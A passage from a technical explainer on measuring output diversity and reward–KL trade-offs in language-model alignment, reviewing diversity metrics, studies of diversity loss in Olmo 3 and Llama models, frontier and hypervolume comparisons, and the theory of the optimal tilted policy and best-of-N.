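A score near 0 means that the answers imply each other, 1 means that they are mostly unrelated, and anything above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. These classifiers are trained on single sentences, so researchers have to split long answers into sentences. Comparing the third sentences of two stories will mostly yield "unrelated", which keeps the score near 1 whatever the stories are about. Contradictions can also come from errors, so a model that gives several different wrong answers to a sum gets a high score.

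The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers. One puts the cosine similarities into a k-by-k table, divides it by k, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to k, the number of answers, when they have nothing in common. It is easier to interpret than a cosine distance, but it usually relies on the same embeddings and is subject to the same errors, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent evidence.

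Counting groups of answers comes closest to what a user would notice. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It matched the human label on 79 of the remaining 100. A model's score is the number of groups its answers form. Each answer is compared with a random member of each existing group in turn, and joins the first group where the classifier judges the two answers equivalent. If there is no such group, the answer starts a new one. Wang and colleagues used this procedure in their comparison of the base and aligned Llama models.

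For the two sets of holiday answers, the measures give:

| Measure | Places | Wordings |
|---|---|---|
| EAD (single words) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.58 | 0 |
| Cosine distance | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| NLI | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Vendi score | 2.56 | 1.42 |
| Groups | 4 | 1 |

The cosine and Vendi rows use an assumed similarity of 0.6 between any two answers in Places and 0.9 in Wordings, and the NLI row uses assumed but plausible classifier outputs. The group counts are those a classifier would give if it made no mistakes. Every measure of meaning ranks the two sets in the opposite order from the measures of wording.

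### Limits of counting groups

Classifier errors matter most when a model has very little diversity. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers 21% of the time, independently at each comparison, it would sort ten answers with the same meaning into about 2.1 groups on average. The error rate is probably lower for near-copies, but a difference between 1.5 and 2 groups still may not mean much.

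A count also ignores balance. Nine answers of one kind and one of another make two groups, and so do five of each.

The number of samples has to match too. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of groups divided by the number of samples shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, because a model's answers have a limited number of different meanings. If the answers split evenly between two meanings, the expected ratio is 0.75 for two samples and 0.20 for ten. The share of pairs that differ in meaning doesn't have this problem, because it estimates the chance that two random answers differ. For this model, it averages 0.5 at any sample size.

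One can also measure how much particular aspects of the answers vary, instead of grouping whole answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label stories by eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and averaged the entropy of the labels. This shows where variety has been lost, but only for the chosen attributes.

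Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in a family were often less diverse. Ten samples from Llama-3.2-1B fell into 6.74 groups on average, compared with 3.20 for Llama-3.1-405B. Springer and colleagues found that label entropy rose with size among base models but fell with size among post-trained models. Comparisons of alignment methods should therefore hold model size fixed.

### The 2023 experiment on RLHF

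Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) write in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that earlier work on RLHF and diversity relied on simple token-level measures such as Self-BLEU. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, trained it further with PPO at β = 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

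The PPO model's per-input diversity was much lower than the SFT model's, by both EAD and cosine distance. Its across-input diversity was also lower, but by much less. Best-of-16's across-input diversity was similar to or higher than the SFT model's, so the reward model alone doesn't explain why the PPO model's was lower. NLI scores showed no meaningful difference between the methods on either kind of diversity.

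The result did not carry over to general instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences between models. They suspected that their measures were at fault, since these suit short texts, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which can distort most diversity scores. The study therefore established a large per-input loss of diversity for one algorithm on short summaries, but did not settle whether the same loss occurs in longer answers.

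In the same study, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to recover diversity lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered per-input diversity. A stronger KL penalty is therefore not a dependable way to trace the quality–diversity curve.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity

Kirk and colleagues could compare only a few stages of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt and used about 500 prompts for most tasks.

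All the checkpoints come from one base model, through three lineages: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and scored only their final answers.

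The losses below are percentages of the base model's cosine distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The same training method affected the lineages quite differently. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in Think to its SFT data, which came from just two teacher models, whereas the Instruct data had more sources. A loss of diversity attributed to DPO or SFT may therefore be due to the training data used.

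This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though, because training for Instruct-SFT began from the Think-SFT checkpoint. Its loss of 38 points is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, a drop of 62 points followed by a gain of 24. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data.

The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they changed little from the base model. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while the final Think and Instruct models won over 97% of their comparisons with the base model. On a plot of quality against diversity, the RL-Zero models would lie close to the base model for these tasks.

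Diversity loss also varies widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. Think retained 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only 22% on PRISM, a set of value-laden questions, where giving a single perspective does more harm.

### Wording up, meaning down

On story prompts, the conclusion depends entirely on the measure:

| Measure | Base | Think (final) |
|---|---|---|
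| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Cosine distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| NLI | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 |

Training more than tripled diversity as measured by EAD, reduced it by nearly two-thirds as measured by cosine distance, and changed it little as measured by NLI, so the conclusion of a paper that reported only one of these metrics would depend on which one it used. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the pattern as varied phrasing of the same content. Part of the rise in EAD might also come from less repetition within each story. If the base model often repeated phrases within a story, its EAD would be low however much its stories differed from each other.

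The reversal doesn't occur on every task. On GSM8K, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and cosine distance also fell, from 0.17 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues avoid relying on any one measure by plotting each of 11 diversity measures against each of 2 quality measures. A smaller comparison should include at least one measure of wording and one of meaning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. To check whether this affected their results, they measured the base model at both temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its cosine distance by 11% on average, EAD by 18% and NLI by 3%, all far less than the 62% drop from SFT. At 1.0, the base model's EAD on stories was 0.36, still well below Think's 0.80, so the reversal also holds.

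However, the check also raised top-p from 0.7 to 0.95. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. Raising it adds variety, which offsets some of the variety lost by lowering the temperature, so the effect of temperature alone may be larger than 11%. The check covered only the base model, and a trained model may respond differently to temperature.

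### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some lost diversity is no loss at all. A model that stops making ten different mistakes becomes less varied and more useful. The reverse happens too. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the final Think model from reasoning, the cosine distance between its Reddit summaries doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323, while its win rate against reference summaries fell from 38.2% to 12.5%. (Their text states that suppressing the reasoning restored diversity on no task, which these scores contradict.)

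On six tasks with checkable answers, they separated the two effects by computing cosine distance twice, once over all 16 answers (D_a) and once over the correct ones only (D_c). The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

and the rest comes from removed errors. If the correct answers stayed as varied as before, the share would be zero.

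The shares that Karouzos and colleagues report don't fully match their own diversity scores. The last two columns below apply the formula to the scores of the final models:

| Task | Reported share | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 57–64% | 70% | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 57–64% | 71% | 70% |
| MATH-Geometry | 57–64% | 71% | 60% |
| MBPP (code) | 38% | 65% | 62% |
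| HumanEval (code) | under 10% | – | 10% |

The reported range of 57–64% covers the three mathematics tasks together. The largest mismatch is on MBPP, where 38% is exactly 100% minus the Instruct figure of 62%, so the text may give the share of removed errors by mistake. By the recalculated figures, real narrowing accounts for most of the loss on every task except HumanEval.

HumanEval is also the least reliable case. D_c needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and only 18% of the base model's HumanEval answers were correct. The base model's score therefore comes from the few problems it could solve, while the trained models' scores cover many more. On any hard task, it would be better to compare D_c only on prompts that both models can solve.

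There is separate evidence that the loss of diversity is not only due to models making fewer errors. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the different final answers a model gives to questions on which all its answers so far are wrong. Reinforcement learning lowered that count below the base model's, so the model was trying fewer answers to these questions without having found a right one. The paper's explanation is that when a model learns to give less varied answers to questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too.

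Variety among correct answers has practical value. On MATH-Algebra, the Think model without its reasoning and one RL-Zero model both solved about 49% of problems on the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

### Counting only the good answers

Another way to allow for errors is to count variety only among valid answers. Shypula and colleagues define effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid answers divided by the number of samples. They tested it on 108 programming prompts that specify the input but leave the task open, with 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a value. Two programs count as the same if they give the same outputs on all the tests, however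 different their code looks.

By this measure, preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, were more diverse than SFT models on code. By embedding distance, they were less diverse. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from preference-tuned models. These results are compatible. Suppose an SFT model writes 16 valid programs out of 32, 12 of them distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 28, 15 of them distinct. The second model repeats itself more, but its effective diversity is 0.47, against 0.38 for the first.

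Shypula and colleagues report the same advantage of preference tuning over SFT for stories, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, but their scores for individual models don't support it. Across four pairs of SFT and DPO models and three prompt formats, effective diversity averages 16.9 for both methods. The Tulu 3 models trained with reinforcement learning average slightly less than their SFT counterparts. The advantage is therefore better supported for code than for stories, though SFT models do score much higher than base models on stories.

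When one compares pairs of programs instead of counting distinct ones, the formula that Shypula and colleagues print treats a working program and a broken one as different. This is harmless if the broken programs have already been removed. Otherwise, if a model alternated between one working program and one broken one, its failures would raise its diversity score.

Zhang and colleagues combine quality and diversity in a utility score. It rates each answer's quality from 1 to 10, gives repeats zero, and weights each answer 20% less than the one before, on the assumption that some users stop asking. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10. Llama-3.2-1B had the most groups of the 20 models tested, but it scored 2.81 to GPT-4o's 3.27 because many of its answers were poor.

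Both scores suit a user who wants several good answers and needs one number to choose a model. They are a bad choice for the diversity axis in a plot of quality against diversity, because better answers would raise a model on both axes. For such a plot, one can discard answers below a stated quality threshold, measure diversity among the rest, and report how many answers each model had left.

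## Tracing a curve for each method and summing it up

Once researchers have chosen their measures, each trained model is one point on the plot. A method's result depends on settings such as β, so researchers run each method at several settings and compare the resulting sets of points.

### The procedure

1. Fix everything the methods share: the reference model, the preference data, the prompts, the training reward and the score that will judge the results. Keep some prompts out of training for the evaluation.
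2. Choose one setting to vary for each method. It can be β, the number of training steps, N for best-of-N, or a target KL, in which case the training software adjusts the penalty to keep drift near the target.
3. Run each method at values far enough apart that the measured KLs of the methods overlap.
4. Sample fresh answers from every model and measure them all in the same way.
5. Discard the dominated points, but leave them on the plot in a paler colour, since noise may be the only reason they are dominated.
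6. Draw the curve and show how uncertain it is.

The same steps work for quality against diversity, but β is a poor setting to vary. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty (a larger β) lowered both quality and diversity. The usual choice is to vary the sampling temperature instead.

The fifth step favours methods with more points, because a frontier keeps the models whose measurements happened to come out high. If all the models are equally good and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the top scorer of 4 will look 0.10 better than it is on average, and the top scorer of 40 will look 0.22 better. Choosing the frontier on half of the test prompts and reporting scores from the other half removes the part of this bias that comes from the prompts.

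Uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of test prompts and from randomness in training. A bootstrap can estimate the first. Sumita and colleagues, for example, redrew their 500 prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. Measuring the second requires repeating the training with different random seeds, and it can be the larger of the two. In one experiment in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, PPO's win rate on summaries was 60.7% over three seeds, with a margin of 5.8 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone would give a standard error of only about 1.5 points.

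### Checkpoints and separate runs

The points on a curve can be checkpoints saved during one run, or models trained separately at different settings. Saving checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, but they share a random seed and an order of training data, so one lucky run raises the whole curve, and twenty checkpoints from one run are much weaker evidence than twenty runs. Many training schedules also make the updates smaller towards the end, so a checkpoint from halfway through a run differs from a model whose training was planned to end there.

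Separately trained models show what a developer would get by choosing a particular β, and their scatter gives some idea of the noise, but training them takes far more compute.

A curve drawn through checkpoints from one unpenalized run can differ from a curve drawn through finished runs with different KL penalties. In the 2022 over-optimisation experiment, a KL penalty raised proxy reward but not gold reward at a given KL. The two curves could therefore coincide when plotted against gold reward but differ when plotted against proxy reward. A plot should at least show which points came from the same run.

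### The 2023 comparison of DPO and PPO

The reward–KL plot by Rafailov and colleagues combines the two kinds of point by showing checkpoints taken every 100 steps from 22 separate runs. The task was to continue a film review positively from its first 2 to 8 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews to make the reference model. They then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used a sentiment classifier to compare every pair of each opening's continuations, which produced 150,000 preference pairs. The same classifier supplied the true reward for the evaluation.

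They varied a different setting for each method:

| Method | Setting | Values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Target KL | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| Unlikelihood training | Weight on making rejected answers less probable | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | Random seed | – |

PPO came in three versions. One used a reward model learned from the pairs, and the other two used the classifier itself, one with standard settings and one with improved settings. If each version ran at all four targets, these methods account for 20 of the 22 runs, which leaves two for fine-tuning on preferred answers.

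Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO strictly dominated PPO. This result is much more informative because they also tested PPO with the true reward. An inaccurate reward model could explain why ordinary PPO lost, but not why PPO also lost when it had the classifier's own scores. The remaining explanation is that PPO was worse at maximising the reward. The comparison doesn't show how close either method came to the best attainable curve.

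The design held constant the reference model, the source of the preferences, the test prompts and the standard of judgement. The goal was positive sentiment as scored by the classifier, so the gold reward measured the goal exactly, whereas a gold reward is usually only an approximation.

The experiment did not control for chance. With 22 runs in all, each PPO and DPO setting apparently had a single run, and evaluating many checkpoints is no substitute for repeating the runs. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO's frontier as the most efficient "by far", so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but we can't tell from the plot how much of it would remain if the runs were repeated. The experiment also did not equalise the effort spent on tuning each method.

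The amount of data between evaluations, which took place every 100 steps, also differed by method. Unless the film-review runs departed from the paper's default, DPO used 64 pairs per step, while the researchers' own version of PPO used 1,024 sampled answers. A hundred steps therefore covered 6,400 pairs for DPO and 102,400 answers for PPO. PPO may have moved far from the reference model before its first evaluation, which would leave its curve with few points at low KL.

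Finally, the classifier always marked the more positive continuation as preferred. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimised a simple, known reward more efficiently than these versions of PPO, but weaker evidence about human preferences, where labels contain mistakes and nobody can compute the true reward.

### A comparison within the noise

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new method, KLQ, in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. KLQ learns to predict how much reward each possible next token will eventually bring, after the KL penalty, and derives the policy from those predictions. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue with a range of KL penalties. Their plot uses only the final model from each run, scored on prompts not used in training.

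The two methods' curves were very similar, and neither rose steadily. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences to noise. The dips support this. The vertical axis shows the reward model's score, which is what training maximised, so perfectly trained models would score higher as the penalty weakened and the KL grew. A dip must then come from noise or incomplete training. (On a plot of gold reward, a fall at high KL could be over-optimisation.)

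The theory also suggests similar curves, because Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. But the experiment can't rule out a modest difference. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, and they say they couldn't run many repeats. They also used default settings that others had tuned for PPO.

A second test did find a difference, with GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferring KLQ's answers to PPO's at every penalty tested. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalise better, but the test used only 32 prompts per task. GPT-4o mini judged each pair in both orders, but the resulting 64 verdicts are not independent. With 32 independent verdicts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The plotted intervals look narrower partly because they are 80% intervals. The test used the same prompts at every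 penalty, so the agreement across penalties is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge's preference is still a good reason to run a larger test.

### Between the points

Most plots join the points with a line. Readers tend to read the line as what the method would achieve at settings in between, but only some kinds of line show this.

The most cautious choice is a staircase. At each level of KL, it shows the highest reward that any of the method's tested models reached at that KL or lower, so it includes only rewards that were measured.

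Any point on the straight line between two models' results is also attainable, though perhaps not by one model. For example, a developer could use each model for a random half of the prompts, which would put average reward, average KL and average per-input diversity halfway between the two models' values. Training at an intermediate β might give a better or a worse result. The β values in the DPO experiment jump from 0.1 to 1, and training can fail at a value between them even if it works at both.

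A smooth fitted curve has no such justification. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* fits a quadratic to each method's points and marks the peak of the fitted curve for its own method. Suppose that three models have these results:

| KL | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 |

Reward appears to rise and then level off at about 6, but the quadratic through these points peaks at a reward of 7.6 at 8 nats, where nobody trained a model. A quadratic also falls as steeply as it rises, whereas the over-optimisation curves described earlier rise quickly and fall slowly. More points usually reduce the error, but the peak to report is still that of the best model tested.

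Brown and colleagues drew their curves with Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This makes noisy curves easier to read, but it would also hide a real collapse at one value of β. Showing the individual points along with the smoothed curve keeps the trend readable and any such collapse visible.

### Reward at a fixed KL and area under the curve

The simplest summary is the reward at a fixed KL, which suits a developer who has a definite limit on drift. But curves can cross, so the ranking can depend on the limit. Suppose that method M has produced two models, with reward gains of 3 at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats, and that method N has produced one, with a gain of 5 at 5 nats. M is better if the limit is 4 nats, but N is better if it is 6. Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the results can therefore often choose which method wins.

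The area under the curve summarizes the whole trade-off in one number. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate selective sampling, which raises the temperature only at points in an answer where a classifier predicts that doing so is safe. The paper plots accuracy on mathematics problems against the diversity of the correct answers at a range of temperatures, joins the points with straight lines, and calculates the area underneath. On GSM8K, selective sampling scored 0.42, compared with 0.38 for the best of the other samplers.

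Before calculating the area, they added the point (0, 0) to every curve, although no sampler had produced it. The choice has some logic, since a sampler with no correct answers has no diversity among them. But it adds a triangle to every score, and the size of that triangle depends on where the real measurements stop. Take a sampler with two measured points:

| Points tested (accuracy, diversity) | Area, with (0, 0) added |
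|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3) | 0.145 |
| The same two, and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.325 |

Testing one extra temperature more than doubles the score of an unchanged sampler. Using the same temperatures for every method doesn't fully solve this, because some methods lose accuracy much faster than others as the temperature rises. Troshin and colleagues also show the curves, where selective sampling has a clear lead at higher temperatures. This supports the ranking too, but the size of the lead in area is hard to interpret. A fairer calculation would measure the area only over the range of accuracy that every method covers.

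### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the area of the region that at least one result dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point (unrelated to the reference model). When higher is better on both axes, each result and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. On a plot of reward against KL, the reference point has low reward and high KL.

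Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, explain the measure's popularity by two properties. Dominated results add nothing to it, and if one set of results is better than another in the sense of dominance, its hypervolume is larger, as long as the reference point is poor enough to include all the results. They say only measures based on hypervolume have the second property.

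Usually, though, neither set dominates the other, and then the ranking can depend on the reference point. Suppose method A has results at (1, 5) and (2, 2), and method B has one result at (3, 2). From (0, 0), A's rectangles have areas of 5 and 4 and overlap by 2, so A scores 7. B scores 3 × 2 = 6. From (1, 1), A's result at (1, 5) has a rectangle of zero width, so A scores only 1, from (2, 2). B scores 2 × 1 = 2, so B now ranks higher.

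Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, give a similar example in which the objectives are minimized. One set leads by 44 to 40 from one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 from another. Such reversals happen only when neither set dominates the other, so that the better set depends on what the user wants. Whoever picks the reference point is then choosing between the sets without having argued for the choice.

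There are rules for choosing the point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a common one, which starts from the worst value on each axis among the non-dominated results and goes a tenth of the range beyond it. When the true frontier is unknown, those results usually come from all the methods in the comparison, so adding a method can move the reference point. Suppose that a third method, C, has one result at (4, 0):

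| Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.8, 1.7), by the rule, from A and B | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| (0.7, −0.5), by the rule, from A, B and C | 4.15 | 5.75 |

Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B, although neither has changed. It is safer to fix the reference point before seeing any results and to report whether a second reasonable choice gives the same ranking.

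For reward against KL, a natural reference point is the reference model's own reward and the largest acceptable KL. Dividing the hypervolume by that largest KL gives the best reward gain available within a KL limit, averaged over all limits from zero to the largest. The choice of largest KL can change which method leads. In the example of M and N, M leads by 26 to 25 with a largest KL of 10 nats, and N leads by 35 to 34 with 12. Plotting the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues did, would also change the areas by giving more weight to small limits.

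Sumita and colleagues show how a reference point can produce a score of zero. They joined layers of a base model and an aligned model, then compared the resulting models with the two originals sampled at different temperatures. Their reference point combined the lower of the two originals' diversity scores at temperature 1 with the lower of their quality scores. For Qwen 2.5, the aligned model had lower quality than its base model, and the scores imply that its semantic diversity was lower too, so the reference point was the aligned model's result at temperature 1. That model could score above zero only if changing the temperature improved both its quality and its diversity at once. It scored 0.00 on both tasks, which is weak evidence about how good its curve was.

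The merged models also had 27 or 31 points per curve, against 11 for each original, and extra points can raise a hypervolume but never lower it. Sumita and colleagues also report a simpler count that doesn't depend on a reference point. On wording and quality, at least 30 of the 31 merged LLaMA 2 models were not dominated by any temperature setting of either original. This count supports their conclusion for LLaMA 2 more directly than the hypervolume does.

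Li and Yao propose another measure that needs no reference point. It is the smallest total distance that one set's results must move to match or beat every result in the other set. A needs to move by 1, from (2, 2) to (3, 2), and B needs to move by 3, from (3, 2) to (3, 5), so A is better. But this measure adds distances along different axes, so it depends on their units. Multiplying every value on the first axis by ten would mean that A needs to move by 10 and B still by 3, so B would be better. Rescaling an axis never changes a ranking by hypervolume, provided the reference point is rescaled too.

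## Computing the best attainable reward for a given drift

An empirical frontier includes only tested methods, so a method can lead it and still be far from the best possible result. For reward against KL, this attainable limit is the highest average reward that any policy could reach at each level of drift, for a fixed reference model and reward. One can estimate it without training anything, using only samples from the reference model and their scores.

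### The optimal policy

Take one prompt and one value of β. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. To see that it solves the standard objective, rearrange the formula to express the reward as β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. For any policy π, this gives

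$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π_β. The tilted policy is therefore the one optimum.

The tilted policy also achieves the highest reward possible at its level of drift. If another policy achieved more reward with no more KL, it would score higher on the objective, which the tilted policy already maximizes. As β falls from a very large value towards zero, the tilted policy moves smoothly from the reference model to one that gives only the highest-scoring answers, passing through every level of drift between them. Varying β therefore traces the whole limit. The slope of the limit at each point is β, so the curve gets flatter as KL grows.

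Suppose that answers A, B and C from the earlier example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model's average reward is then 0.5, and the tilted policies are:

| β | A | B | C | Reward gain | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.564 | 0.297 | 0.268 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.087 | 1.061 | 1.113 |

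No policy with a drift of 0.297 can gain more than 0.564 in reward. With many prompts, the policy with the highest average reward for a given average KL uses the same β on every prompt, so it drifts further on prompts where the rewards vary more.

Two methods that come very close to the limit at the same drift will give nearly the same distribution of answers. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy drifts no further than π_β and its reward is at most ε lower, its KL from π_β is at most ε/β. The guarantee weakens as β falls. A shortfall of 0.1 allows a KL of 0.1 nats at β = 1 and 1 nat at β = 0.1.

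### The size of the gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain along the limit. They start from the same expression for the reward, β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z, and average it twice. Averaged over the tilted policy's answers, it gives β times the reverse KL, plus β log Z. Averaged over the reference model's answers, it gives minus β times the forward KL, plus β log Z. Subtracting the second from the first removes Z:

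$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big]$$

In the last row of the table, 0.5 × (1.061 + 1.113) is 1.087, as it should be.

The Gaussian case shows what shape to expect. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting then moves the mean up by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, and both KL divergences equal σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

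$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL, so quadrupling the KL doubles the gain. Gao and colleagues used this square root as their measure of distance.

For other distributions, the square-root formula can serve as an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) if the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A reference model that produces excellent answers more often can have a higher bound. The σ in the bound may have to be larger than the rewards' standard deviation. In the three-answer example, using the standard deviation of 0.67 would give a maximum gain of 0.52 at a drift of 0.297, but the true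 limit is 0.56.

### Estimating the limit from samples

The formula with two KL divergences requires the optimal policy, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance between the reward and the tilting weight, taken over the reference model's own answers. In practice, the procedure for each prompt is:

1. Draw n answers from the reference model and score them.
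2. Choose β and give each answer a weight of exp(r/β).
3. Estimate the gain as the weighted average reward minus the plain average.
4. Estimate the KL as the weighted average reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 with other values of β, using the same answers.

For example, four answers with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 have weights of 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39 at β = 1. The weighted average reward is 1.46 and the plain average is 1, so the estimated gain is 0.46. The average weight is 3.46, so the estimated KL is 1.46 − log 3.46, or 0.22 nats. Averaging the estimated gain and KL over the prompts gives one point on the limit.

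The errors of both estimates shrink as 1/√n, but they start out very large at high KL, because a small β puts nearly all the weight on the few best answers in the sample. In the Gaussian case, about 1 in 44 of the reference model's answers would score as high as an average answer from the optimal policy at 2 nats. At 8 nats, only about 1 in 32,000 would, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

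The estimated reward also can't exceed the highest reward in the sample, and the estimated KL can't exceed log n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that samples of 10 or 100 answers gave a limit that was too low and stopped too early, whereas the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 answers nearly coincided over most of the range. Reports should therefore show the estimated limit alongside the curve from a tenth of the sample, and readers should disregard the estimate where the two curves separate.

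### The KL and win rate of best-of-N

Best-of-N needs no training, so one can calculate its position on the plot, starting with its win rate against the reference model when the reward itself is the judge. Each comparison uses N + 1 answers drawn from the reference model. Best-of-N selects the highest-reward answer from N of them, and the remaining one serves as the reference model's answer. Each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), if there are no ties.

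For the KL, replace each answer's reward by its quantile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. Under the reference model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over best-of-N's answers gives log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/N. Hence

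$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the same answer can appear twice. Take a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At N = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats.

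The formula is accurate when N times the probability of the returned answer is far below 1, as with most long answers. It fails on prompts with short, predictable answers, such as a question about the capital of France, where the paper found it loose at N of about 20. Plots that use the formula therefore put best-of-N too far to the right, which understates its performance. For such prompts, the paper proposes an estimator based on ε, the reference model's probability for the returned answer:

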